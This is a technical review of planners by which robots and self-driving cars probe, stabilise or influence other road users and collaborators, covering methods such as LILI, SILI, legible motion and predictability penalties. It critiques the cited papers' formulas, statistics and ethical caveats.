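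The planner takes the branching time as an input each time it solves the game. It therefore plans for information it expects to receive, but its objective doesn't reward moves that would reveal the other agent's intent sooner. This works for a pedestrian who will soon step left or right anyway, but less well for the merging car, because cooperative and uncooperative drivers behave alike until the car does something.

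### Drawing a clear response without an exploration term

Mustafa and colleagues want the benefits of probing without a reward for information, a simplified driver model or an explicit belief about driver types. Their planner generates many candidate plans by randomly changing the controls in its current plan. For each candidate, a neural network called SMART simulates the surrounding traffic several times. Much as a language model writes one word at a time, SMART samples each vehicle's next short movement based on what all the vehicles, including the planner's own car, have done so far. The simulated traffic therefore responds differently to an assertive plan than to a timid one.

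Every simulated future has a likelihood, the product of the probabilities of the movements the network drew. The planner turns the futures for each vehicle into a smooth map of where that vehicle may be, centred on the simulated positions and with more weight on the likelier futures. It recomputes the weights at every step of the plan. The chance of hitting a particular vehicle is the part of its map that overlaps with the car, and the chance of hitting anyone is

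1 − Π_a (1 − P_a),

where P_a is the chance of hitting vehicle a. A plan's cost adds up its deviation from the route, its speed error and its risk. The risk has a part proportional to the chance of a collision and a large fixed penalty when that chance passes a threshold.

The car averages all the candidate plans, weighting candidate i in proportion to exp(−S_i/β), where S_i is its score and lower is better. A smaller β shifts more weight to the plans with the lowest scores. The car carries out the first control of the averaged plan, observes the traffic and plans again. To save computation, the planner groups similar candidates and runs the network once per group.

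Mustafa and colleagues argue that the planner reduces uncertainty even though its cost function has no explicit term for it. When a plan leaves it unclear whether another driver will yield, that driver's possible positions cover a lot of road, and some overlap with the car's path. A plan that prompts a clear response concentrates the probability on a few consistent futures, which lowers the estimated risk.

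Making the driver's intention clear lowers the risk only if the driver is going to yield. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of a collision if the driver keeps going and none if the driver yields. If the driver is equally likely to do either, the risk is 20%. If a more assertive version of the plan raises the chance of yielding to 90%, the risk falls to 4%, perhaps below the threshold for the fixed penalty. But if the plan made it clear that the driver would keep going, the risk would rise to 40%. Penalizing risk therefore favours plans that make drivers yield, regardless of how they do so.

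The planner also can't plan to merge if the other driver yields and back off otherwise, which was the source of value in the dual-control example. Each candidate plan is one fixed series of controls, scored against all the predicted futures at once. The car does learn from responses, because the network receives the latest traffic data every time the car replans, but the planner doesn't account for that learning when deciding whether to edge in. In the simulations, when the other driver refused to yield, the "keeps going" futures quickly became dominant, which raised the estimated risk and steered the car away.

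The planner may also count likelihood twice, if the sampling and weighting steps work as described. The network draws likely futures more often, and the planner then gives each of them more weight. A driver with an 80% chance of yielding would yield in about eight of ten samples, each with four times the weight of a refusal, so the planner would act as if the chance were 94%. Responses would then look clearer than the network predicts.

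Despite this, the results on the nuPlan simulator are good, as the earlier table shows. The full planner wasn't simply more reckless than the alternatives. On the on-ramp it averaged 8.3 seconds, longer than two of the planners that crashed more often (7.5 and 7.8 seconds), because it waited when the approaching driver wouldn't yield. The predict-then-plan car took 11.5 seconds and still crashed in some runs.

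One of the alternatives used the same network and candidate plans but kept the probabilities of the futures fixed throughout each plan, which isolates the effect of letting them change.

| Outcome | Probabilities fixed | Full planner |
|---|---|---|
| Completed merges, adjacent lane | 56.25% | 75% |
| Average merge time | 12.3 s | 11.8 s |
| Collisions, on-ramp merge | 15% | 0% |
| Collisions, unprotected left turn | 10% | 0% |
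| Deadlocks, unprotected left turn | 30% | 5% |

All five comparisons favour the full planner, but they rest on very few events. If the merge rates come from 16 runs, as the fractions suggest, the full planner completed 12 merges and the best alternative 10. Zero collisions in 20 runs doesn't establish that collisions are rare, since a planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Because the drivers were simulated, the tests also can't show how people respond to a car that edges towards them.

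### Probing within a risk limit

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) keeps the explicit information term but limits what the car may do to gain information. Its planner holds beliefs at two levels. The upper level covers the other driver's intention, such as aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and the lower level covers how the driver carries it out, since a driver can yield by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. The objective combines the expected uncertainty after a move with a term that steers the interaction towards behaviour the designers have marked as safe and cooperative.

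To apply the limit, the planner simulates 100 futures for each kind of behaviour and rejects a move if the average cost of the worst 5% exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this measure conditional value at risk. A probe that usually goes well but occasionally ends very badly can fail this test even if its average cost across all outcomes is acceptable.

The information term is printed with the wrong sign. As written, the planner minimises −λ_H times the expected entropy, which would make the car act to increase its uncertainty. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in the program.

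Chakravarty and colleagues ran 500 simulations per planner in each of two scenarios. Their car merged successfully in 96% of runs, compared with 92% for the best alternative planner, and crossed an intersection without traffic signals in 94%, compared with 88%. It failed half as often in both scenarios, and with 500 runs this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The car took 2.0 seconds to merge, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the other planners, and kept a smaller gap to the next vehicle, which they describe as deliberate.

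One alternative was an earlier probing planner without a risk limit, from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023). It had the lowest success rate in both simulated scenarios, 82% and 78%, so probing alone evidently doesn't guarantee good driving.

The weak point is that the simulated driver responded to the car deterministically. A probe works best on someone who always responds the same way to the same action, and real drivers sometimes brake for reasons unrelated to the probe. Even with this predictable driver, the method failed in dense, very fast traffic, where the car had little room for a meaningful probe. The car sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver, committed to an unsafe path and crashed.

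Chakravarty and colleagues report that the other driver at the intersection took the car's small probes as a commitment to cross first, and yielded. The probes partly caused the response they were meant to reveal. A driver who would have gone first if the car had stood still now looks cooperative. That response is enough for the car to cross this intersection, but it is a poor guide to what the driver wanted.

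### Bringing a person to a revealing choice

If a person making breakfast fetches oats, they could be making oatmeal or a parfait, and a robot that only watches may have to wait several more steps before the two recipes differ. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer the task towards what they call a critical decision point, a state in which people with different goals would do different things next.

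The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a bank of policies that describe ways a person might pursue it. Averaging over the bank gives the probability of each next action for someone with that goal. The robot then adds up how much these probabilities differ between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)).

Here s is the state, π_i gives the action probabilities under goal i, and D measures the distance between two distributions. D can be the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With four goals there are six pairs, so M is 6 if each goal leads to a different action, 4 if the goals split two against two, and 0 if all four lead to the same action. A state counts as a critical decision point when M exceeds a chosen threshold.

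Unlike information gain, M does not depend on what the robot already believes. With 30 recipes there are 435 pairs. Once the robot has narrowed the choice to oatmeal or parfait, only one pair still matters, but M still includes all 435. Ghose and colleagues regard this independence as an advantage, because a robot that follows its current belief may pursue states that only seem informative. In the cooking task, however, they compare the goal probabilities inferred from past actions with those inferred from imagined future actions, which makes the calculation depend on the robot's belief again.

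To choose a move, the robot builds a look-ahead tree in which its own actions alternate with the person's likely replies. It scores the state at the end of each path for progress and informativeness. It then takes the first step on the highest-scoring path, watches what the person does, updates its belief and builds a new tree. Because it picks the single best path, it partly treats the person's replies as if it could choose them too. Restricting the tree to likely replies limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

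The printed formula needs care. The robot minimises

cost = λ₁ × task score + λ₂ × divergence,

and with positive weights this penalises the very disagreement that makes a state revealing. The cooking version probably escapes the problem, because Ghose and colleagues compute the "dissimilarity" as cosine similarity, which falls as two beliefs move apart. Minimising it therefore rewards a change of belief. The task score in that version has the same trouble, since it rises when an action suits many recipes, and the robot is meant to prefer such actions. Minimising it as printed would do the reverse. In the hide-and-seek version the robot minimises the distance between the person and the nearest critical decision point, and there the sign is right.

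### Cooking one of 30 meals

In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns working on a single meal. It is one of 30 variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew, and only the person knows which. When the meal could be either salad or stew, the robot gathers the remaining ingredients that both need and leaves them on the counter. The person then has to put the kale into the bowl for salad or the pan for stew, which lets the robot see which one they are making.

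Ghose and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the goal, using 10,000 valid action sequences per recipe. The network identified the right recipe in 84% of held-out cases. The robot looked four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move, for up to 625 paths. The researchers compared this approach with an information-gain planner adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, a version of critical decision points that ignored earlier actions, and Bayesian Delegation, which updates its belief from observations and helps with the most likely goal.

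The table gives the number of steps beyond what the recipe required. In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes.

| Method | Simulation, average over 30 recipes | Physical robot, smoothie | Physical robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
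| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the robot with the full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the recipe and its last wrong guess around the middle. Yet it wasted less than one step on average, evidently because most of its early moves were useful whichever recipe turned out to be right.

In an ablation, Ghose and colleagues removed one part of the cost at a time, and the results support the same conclusion. A robot that only preferred widely useful actions predicted the goal well but took many unnecessary steps. A robot that only tried to change its belief took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted the goal poorly. The names of the two terms would suggest the opposite. The first robot probably predicted the goal well because it used up the steps that all the recipes share, leaving the person only steps that reveal the goal.

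That depends on the rules of the task, which require the person to act on every turn and never repeat an action. In a real kitchen, someone whose robot had fetched all the common ingredients might stand back and let it carry on.

The information-gain planner did badly because it chose actions that would make it certain quickly, such as fetching tomatoes that the recipe didn't need. Ghose and colleagues blame the method for converging on a goal without checking that it is right. But a correct calculation of information gain averages over the person's possible replies, and if the model is accurate, no move can be expected to make the robot more confident in a wrong goal. The comparison is therefore better evidence against this adaptation of information gain than against the idea itself.

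The simulated cook followed the same task descriptions that define the recipes. In the physical trials, a robot arm and one of the researchers, acting as the cook, prepared two meals per method with plastic food. The researcher always began with the same action and described each step aloud. These trials show that the system runs on a real robot. Its ability to infer what a person wants to make has not been tested with someone who doesn't know how it works, forgets an ingredient or decides halfway through to make something else.

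### Probing an opponent

Ghose and colleagues also tried the method on hide-and-seek, where the other agent would prefer to keep its intentions hidden. A seeker robot has to catch a hider that is following one of several routes to a hiding place. When the hider sees the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive manoeuvre and then returns to its route.

The seeker shows itself so that the hider runs towards a critical decision point. The seeker then moves out of sight, the hider resumes its route, and the hider's next turn reveals where it is going. A seeker that simply closed in on the hider did worse because it kept appearing in view. Each time, the hider broke off to escape, so the seeker saw evasive moves instead of the route it was trying to identify.

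In simulation, the seeker that used critical decision points caught the hider sooner than both alternatives in all four environments, with 20 games in each. On physical robots, it took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider over 30 games, compared with about 51 for the seeker that closed in and about 66 for one that explored at random. A researcher steered the hider in those games but had to follow one of six routes already in the seeker's bank. Neither of the two tasks involved a person with a goal of their own.

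A hider who understood the seeker's method could take a detour before the critical point, or feint there and double back. The seeker couldn't represent this, because it assumes that the hider's route stays the same throughout a game. Most probing methods make a similar assumption. Sadigh and colleagues treat the driver's internal state as fixed during the interaction, and contingency games assign each pedestrian one true intention. This is reasonable for a merge that lasts a few seconds, but much less so when the same people meet the same machines every day and can learn that a car edging towards them is only testing how they react. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* proposes dropping the fixed model of the person in future work, so that the planner can learn how the person adapts to it.

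## The case for settling the other agent into a steady strategy

People who meet the same machine every day change how they treat it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that slows down ahead of roadworks so that the driver behind slows down too. This works the first time, but a driver who saw no reason for the braking may overtake the next time. The car's planner had learned that this driver brakes when the car brakes, and that is no longer true.

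Engineers call this problem non-stationarity. A planner can try to learn how the driver changes, or it can act so that the driver stops changing. On this second view, the planner gains most from a steady driver, because it can then learn one best response and keep using it. The second approach reuses most of the methods of the first.

### Learning a strategy that nobody can observe

Xie and colleagues call their method LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. It describes the other agent's current way of behaving with a short list of numbers, eight in their implementation. This list is the latent strategy. It stays fixed during an encounter and may change before the next one, depending on what happened:

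next strategy ~ f(current strategy, events of this encounter).

The robot never observes the other agent's strategy, so LILI learns it indirectly by training two neural networks together. An encoder reads the record of one encounter (the robot's positions, actions and rewards) and outputs the eight numbers. A decoder uses those numbers to reconstruct where each of the robot's actions led in the next encounter and what reward followed. It can do this well only if the numbers capture the aspects of the other agent that affect the robot.

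Another network chooses the robot's actions based on the situation and the predicted strategy. Reinforcement learning trains this network to maximise reward over the whole series of encounters, which is what leads the robot to influence the other agent. The robot can accept a slightly worse result now if that leads the other agent to a more useful strategy next time. If the network were trained to maximise reward only in the current encounter, the robot would just adapt to the predicted strategy.

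The experiment that shows this best is a chasing game. A robot, represented by a point, tries to get close to a target hidden somewhere on a circle. The target moves about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot ends an encounter inside the circle, and the same distance counterclockwise if it ends outside. The robot starts off-centre, so some target positions are closer to it than others.

The best rival method assumed that the target moved independently of the robot, and it learned to stay in the middle of the circle. A version of LILI that considered one encounter at a time reached the target accurately but let it wander. The full version learned to stop slightly short of the target or overshoot it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. Xie and colleagues describe this as trapping the other agent, which here is a rule for moving a dot. Trapping a person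 would raise moral questions. The full version's final reward was −0.72, where zero is best, compared with −0.54 for an oracle that could see the target and −5.05 for soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm with no model of the other agent.

In the other simulations, every strategy was equally useful to the robot, so influencing the other agent made no difference. The remaining test of influence was a game of air hockey between two robot arms. The striker aimed left, middle or right, away from where the blocker had last blocked. The blocker got a bonus for blocking on the left. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, against 44% for soft actor-critic, and it drew 41% of shots to the left. LILI could have drawn at most 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

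Xie and colleagues had planned a study with ten or more people, but pandemic restrictions delayed the work, and the full version of LILI was too brittle to play against humans. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people's shots were imperfect. The version without influence played one human expert and blocked 29 of 40 shots, while soft actor-critic blocked 18 of 40. The result suggests that modelling a person's changing strategy helps, at least against this player, but it isn't evidence that a robot can steer that strategy.

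A person may also judge the robot by more than the last encounter. When the target in the chasing game responded to the majority of the last three encounters, LILI's reward fell only from −0.72 to −0.90, but with eleven encounters, it fell to −4.49, not far above soft actor-critic's −5.16. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories because human reasoning is limited, but they did not test this.

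### Rewarding the robot for stability

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, argue that steering the other agent towards the most rewarding strategy, though best in principle, takes too much data, because the robot has to learn how every strategy leads to every other and how to play against each one. They give the example of a volleyball that drops exactly between two teammates. A player could build a detailed model of when the partner goes for such balls, or just step back every time, so that the partner learns to go for them.

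Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward. Let z_j be the other agent's strategy in encounter j, and let d measure the distance between two strategies. Two consecutive strategies are pairwise stable if

d(z_{j+1}, z_j) < ε

for some small ε. The robot's reward is then

R = (1 − b) × R_task + b × R_stable, with R_stable = −d(z_j, z_{j−1}).

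The weight b runs from 0, where the robot optimizes only for the task, to 1, where it optimizes only for keeping the other agent's strategy the same. Wang and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. Since the robot can't observe the strategies, it measures the distance between its predictions of them.

This reward compares consecutive encounters, so it is stricter than the one in an earlier method called SMiRL, which rewards familiarity. An agent that keeps switching between three well-known strategies never does anything unfamiliar, but it may still be hard to play against. LILI's trapped target would also count as unstable, because it moves after every encounter.

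Distances between predicted strategies were noisy, so in most tasks SILI sorts strategies into a few categories and gives a stability reward of −1 if the category has changed and 0 if it hasn't.

### Seven tasks with a way to hold the partner still

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, four of them versions of the chasing game. They compared it with LILI, SMiRL, soft actor-critic and an oracle that had access to the other agent's strategy.

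| Task | What holds the other agent steady | Result for SILI |
|---|---|---|
| Chase, 3 positions | Ending outside the circle | Level with the oracle |
| Chase, 8 positions | Ending outside the circle | Ahead of the methods that couldn't see the strategy |
| Chase, any position on the circle | Ending outside the circle | Close to the oracle |
| Chase, unequal positions | Ending outside the circle; the stable position is farther away | Settled there, while other methods chased nearer, shifting targets |
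| Overtaking a slower car | Moving to the left lane early enough | The only method that learned to avoid every collision |
| Robot arm reaching for a hidden goal | Ending with the arm above a set height | Close to the oracle |
| Finding a goal from a speaker's signals | Passing near the speaker | Ahead of the oracle |

SILI beat the oracle in the last task. The speaker signals which of three goals is correct, but may switch to a different code unless the listener passes close to the speaker. The oracle is told which code is in use, but still has to learn what the signals mean in each code. SILI made a detour past the speaker, which kept a single code in use, so it had only that one to learn.

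SILI found the detour after about 250 encounters. LILI found it after about 1,250 but then gave it up, because its task reward dropped during the detour and no other reward offset the loss. If a car met the same driver once every working day, 250 encounters would take about a year and 1,250 about five. SILI's speed is a real advantage, but it would still learn slowly on a daily commute.

Across the seven tasks, SILI never did worse than the methods without access to the other agent's strategy. But the designers gave every task a simple way to hold the other agent steady, so the results show that SILI can find one where it exists, but not that one exists for people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stabilising isn't always possible. The air-hockey striker, for example, changes its aim after every shot whatever the blocker does.

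Stabilising did hurt performance when b was too high. Wang and colleagues varied b from 0 to 1 in the chase with three positions. Below 0.4, the robot didn't learn to stabilise the target and earned less task reward. It did best with b between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it kept the target still but made less effort to reach it. The researchers suggest starting with a high b and lowering it, so that the robot first settles the other agent and then learns how to respond.

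### When stability costs nothing

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which stabilising shouldn't reduce the task reward in the long run. The other agent must have a strategy that the robot can keep it in, and that strategy must be worth at least as much to the robot as any other. If V*(s, z) is the most the robot can earn from starting state s against strategy z, the stable strategy z_k has to satisfy

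V*(s, z_k) ≥ V*(s, z) for every other z.

If V* is the value of playing against a partner who never changes, the condition leaves out the reward lost by keeping the partner that way. In the speaker task, the robot has to make a detour in every encounter. The detour is worthwhile there, but a longer one could lose more reward than a steady code adds, even if all the codes were equally good.

Most of the tests satisfy the condition because the other agent's strategies are equally good for the robot. Read literally, the condition fails in the chase with unequal positions, where the stable position is farther away. SILI still beat its rivals there, because they couldn't keep track of the nearer positions. Stabilising can therefore help even when the steady strategy is worse, as long as the robot can't learn to exploit the better ones.

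An example with invented numbers shows both sides of this. A car meets the same driver every morning at a merge. If the car always waits, the driver always holds speed, and the car merges behind for a reward of 0.4. If the car merges more actively, the driver alternates, leaving a gap in front one day and behind the next. The car gets a reward of 1.0 for picking the right gap and −0.6 for the wrong one. A car that has learned the pattern gets 1.0 each day, while one that guesses averages 0.2. The stability reward is 0 if the driver repeats the previous day's behavior and −1 otherwise.

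| Weight on stability, b | Steady driver | Alternating driver, pattern learned | Alternating driver, car guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

While the car is still guessing, the steady driver is better for it even when b is zero. This is the situation Wang and colleagues have in mind. Once the car has learned the pattern, the steady driver wins only if

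0.4(1 − b) > 1.0(1 − b) − b,

which means b above 0.375. At their usual setting of 0.5, the car would hold the driver to the steady strategy and give up 60% of the task reward it could have had.

The threshold also depends on the units of the task reward. If the designers multiplied all the task rewards by ten, the threshold would rise from 0.375 to about 0.86, even though the road was the same. So knowing that a value of b works well in one task is little help in choosing b for another. Lowering b over time would help, but a car that has spent months keeping a driver steady has little data on what the driver does otherwise. It may never learn that alternating was better.

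The alternating driver also shows that stability and predictability are different. A driver who strictly alternates is perfectly predictable to a car that knows the pattern, with a response entropy of zero, yet gets the worst possible stability score. LILI reached 91% against a striker that never repeated its aim, so a robot can do well against an agent that keeps changing. The argument for stabilising the other agent therefore depends mainly on how long a robot takes to learn, and it weakens as robots learn faster or share data across a fleet.

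### Motion that other people can anticipate

A planner can also help others settle by being predictable itself. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which engineers had tended to treat as the same property. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

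Suppose a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together. The predictable path goes straight to it, but for the first half of the movement the hand could be heading for either. The legible path swings out to the right, which looks odd but rules out the left-hand object almost at once. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model both with a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. A path's predictability is exp(−C), so costlier paths are exponentially less expected. Its legibility depends on the probability the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing part of the path, which follows from Bayes' rule:

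P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

Exaggerating a movement helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novice users recognised the robot's goal better when it exaggerated moderately, but beyond a certain threshold they became less confident that they knew what it was doing. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation. In its model, the observer allows for the possibility that the robot is doing something they haven't thought of. A very roundabout path makes that possibility seem more likely, and the observer may decide that the robot is broken.

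In a physical collaboration task described in Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), predictable and legible motion appeared to improve performance and make teamwork more fluent. The robot also has to choose what to make clear. When two people meet in a corridor, knowing which side each will pass on may matter more than knowing where either is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) sets out to test that hypothesis with a robot in a hallway.

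### Planning to match a forecast of oneself

Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), build predictability into a planner for traffic. Their planner has a model that forecasts everyone on the road, including its own car. It treats the forecast for its own car as an estimate of what others expect it to do, and adds a penalty for plans that depart from it:

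cost = Σ_k [task cost at step k + γ^k × λ × KL(plan at step k ‖ forecast at step k)].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the plan and the forecast are bell curves with the same spread σ, the divergence equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². With a spread of one metre, a plan one metre from the expected position gives a divergence of 0.5, and a plan two metres away gives 2. The weight λ sets how much predictability matters. The discount γ is less than one, so the near future counts more, because observers will update their forecasts later anyway.

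Chiva Gil and colleagues still use a predict-then-plan approach. They choose a plan that fits the forecast, so that the forecast is more likely to come true, instead of computing a new forecast for each plan.

The direction of the KL divergence is unclear. The derivation uses KL(plan ‖ forecast), but the practical instructions use KL(forecast ‖ plan). The difference matters when the forecast includes paths on both sides of an obstacle. The first version gives the car only a small penalty for committing to one side. The second pulls a narrow plan towards the average of the two paths, which runs into the obstacle.

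The first experiment shows that too much predictability can reinforce an observer's mistake. A robot heads for one of two goals while a simulated observer believes, with 70% probability, that it is heading for the other. The higher λ is, the more slowly the observer corrects the mistake. When λ is 20 or 40, the robot's movements strengthen the false belief, and the robot never reaches its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that behaviour which only meets people's expectations can leave their false beliefs in place, and compare it to a white lie. A legible robot would have corrected the observer early by exaggerating its turn.

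### Robots that share one forecast

Chiva Gil and colleagues then let several robots interact, all planning this way with the same prediction model. In three swapping tasks the robots exchanged places on an open floor, with 50 runs per setting. In two traffic tasks they drove through a T-junction or merged, with 30 runs per setting. The table reports deadlocks and planning effort, which measures how much a robot revises its plan from one moment to the next. Less revision usually means that the robot has anticipated the others better. (A survey, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), cites earlier evidence that robots with clear intentions reduce people's planning effort too.)

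| Task | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, symmetrical | Planning effort | 2.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Swap, asymmetrical | Planning effort | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Double crossing | Planning effort | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| T-junction | Deadlocks | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| T-junction | Planning effort | 1.37 | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Lane merge | Deadlocks | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane merge | Planning effort | 2.08 | 3.51 | 3.32 |

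The robots in the symmetrical swap can pass on the left or the right, as long as they all choose the same side. The shared forecast leans slightly towards one side, and the penalty turns that lean into what Chiva Gil and colleagues call a "soft social convention". The penalty prevents deadlocks for the same reason. Without it, two hesitant cars each forecast that the other will hesitate, so both keep waiting. When the penalty was included, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers typically do.

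Planning effort rose in the traffic tasks. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that didn't quite follow the road, which kept pulling the cars off their path and making them correct. The comparison also makes the penalty look somewhat worse than it is, because a car stuck in a deadlock has little need to revise its plan.

### A test against traffic that couldn't react

The last experiment used recorded human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Chiva Gil and colleagues replaced one recorded car with their planner and replayed the others, with 30 runs per setting in four selected scenes.

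| Scene | Collisions at λ = 0 / 75 / 120 | Metres travelled at λ = 0 / 75 / 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43.3% / 0% / 0% | 74.5 / 68.4 / 55.8 |
| Crossing 2 | 86.6% / 0% / 23.3% | 75.8 / 55.4 / 37.5 |
| Intersection | 26.6% / 0% / 0% | 69.7 / 72.7 / 71.9 |
| Emergency | 53.3% / 0% / 0% | 61.4 / 68.9 / 60.1 |

Collisions dropped sharply, but the recorded drivers followed their original paths and couldn't react to the planner. The test therefore can't show that a predictable car makes human drivers easier to predict or helps them coordinate with it better.

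This test also favours the method, because in the original scene the other drivers had already left room for the car that the planner replaced. A planner that copied that car's path and timing exactly would never crash, and the penalty pushes the planner towards a forecast trained to imitate such drivers. As λ rose, the planner's path came closer to the original driver's in all four scenes. Chiva Gil and colleagues give the related explanation that a car gets better forecasts of the traffic around it when it drives like the cars in the training data. That benefit is real and would carry over to live traffic if the forecasts stayed accurate there. But the planner without the penalty was a weak baseline, since it crashed in more than half of all runs.

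At the highest weight, collisions returned in the second crossing in 7 of 30 runs. The car covered only half the distance it had without the penalty, so it may have been in the wrong place when the recorded traffic came through. A real driver might have braked for it.

Chiva Gil and colleagues claim the benefits hold even when only one car plans this way. The replay test is their only evidence for this in traffic, since all the robots in the earlier tasks used the penalty. They suggest carmakers could standardize on one prediction model, which would recreate the conditions of the tests that worked best. But human drivers wouldn't be running that model, and a driver who knows exactly what a car will do can exploit the car.

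## The case for keeping the other agent unsure in repeated encounters

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports that people learn to get past a predictable car within a dozen encounters, and argues that the planner should therefore stay somewhat unpredictable. The goal is still to make people's responses predictable, since people who are unsure what the car will do should keep yielding to it.

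### How quickly people adapt

In the first study, people shared a simulated road with a leader-follower car that earned reward for slowing them down without crashing. They met it 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and scored points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass.

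Online participants passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers got further along the road by the end (p < 0.001). They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better handling of the simulator probably doesn't explain the change. But every participant faced the same kind of car, and some may have learned how it behaved, or just that a simulated crash hurts nobody.

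People adapted much faster than the learning robots that try to stabilise a partner's behaviour. These drivers changed their behaviour within 12 encounters, while SILI needed about 250 to find its detour past the speaker.

### Why doubt can make people yield

The earlier game of chicken shows why an unsure driver might give way. With those payoffs, the driver does better by yielding whenever the chance that the car will go is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. So a driver who is 90% sure that the car will back down should still yield, because the remaining 10% chance of a crash is above that threshold.

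Drivers would respond the same way to a car that was certain to go, but a planner that penalises collisions will brake if the driver keeps coming, and people can discover this. If drivers remain unsure, a car that would give way keeps some of the advantage of one that wouldn't. This makes the method close to a bluff, and it could be criticised as manipulative.

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* builds the bluff into the planner's reward:

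reward = task reward + λ × H(driver's belief after this encounter).

The driver watches the car and updates a belief about whether it is trying to avoid collisions at all. The planner receives a higher reward when the driver remains unsure. The paper includes an explicit warning that such a robot may "mislead" people. Two simpler methods tested in the paper add random noise to the car's controls or reward the car for following a different path each time.

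The car that kept drivers unsure of its motives slowed all five types of simulated driver significantly more than the leader-follower car or the noisy car did. Two of the five types imitated the drivers from the first study, one based on their first four encounters and the other on their last four.

The researchers then tested the method on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. Each person encountered two drones, 25 times each. The leader-follower drone backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person was very close. The randomly switching drone spent significantly less time in reverse (p < 0.001), which the researchers count as greater influence.

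This measure depends partly on the drone's own rule, since a drone that backs off only at close range will reverse less even if the person walks as before. The researchers didn't test a drone that always waited until the person was close, so the study can't separate the effect of unpredictability from that of assertiveness. The study also gives only weak evidence that influence fades. The leader-follower drone spent more time in reverse during the last eight crossings than the first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The main test statistic implies 328 pairs of crossings, but 11 people making 25 crossings each would give 275.

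### Planning around a person who changes

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put both kinds of change into one planning problem. A person's strategy z, such as driving aggressively or defensively, can change from one moment or encounter to the next. A slower variable φ describes the rules or beliefs that determine how the strategy changes. With s as the state of the road, the model is

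- person's action = π(s, z)
- next z = g_s(s, both agents' actions, z, φ)
- next φ = g_l(s, both agents' actions, φ)

The planner can see s but has to infer z and φ. It chooses actions based on their total reward over all the encounters. If merging in front of a driver works today but makes that driver more aggressive next week, the planner counts both effects.

Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier planners are simplified versions of this one. The leader-follower planner leaves out φ and treats the person as already knowing the car's plan. Methods such as LILI let z change but keep φ fixed, so they can learn that a driver brakes when the car merges, but they don't model the driver giving up that rule. They also plan as if the hidden variables will become clear at the next step, so they assign no value to probing. The drone's reward for keeping people unsure is a further simplification,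 in which the robot plans one change of belief ahead.

The full framework has no reward for unpredictability, so a planner that solves it will be unpredictable only when that increases its reward. Sometimes another approach works better. In one simulation, the driver starts trying to lead if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. The car can keep this driver deferential by limiting how often it merges, even if its merges follow a completely regular pattern.

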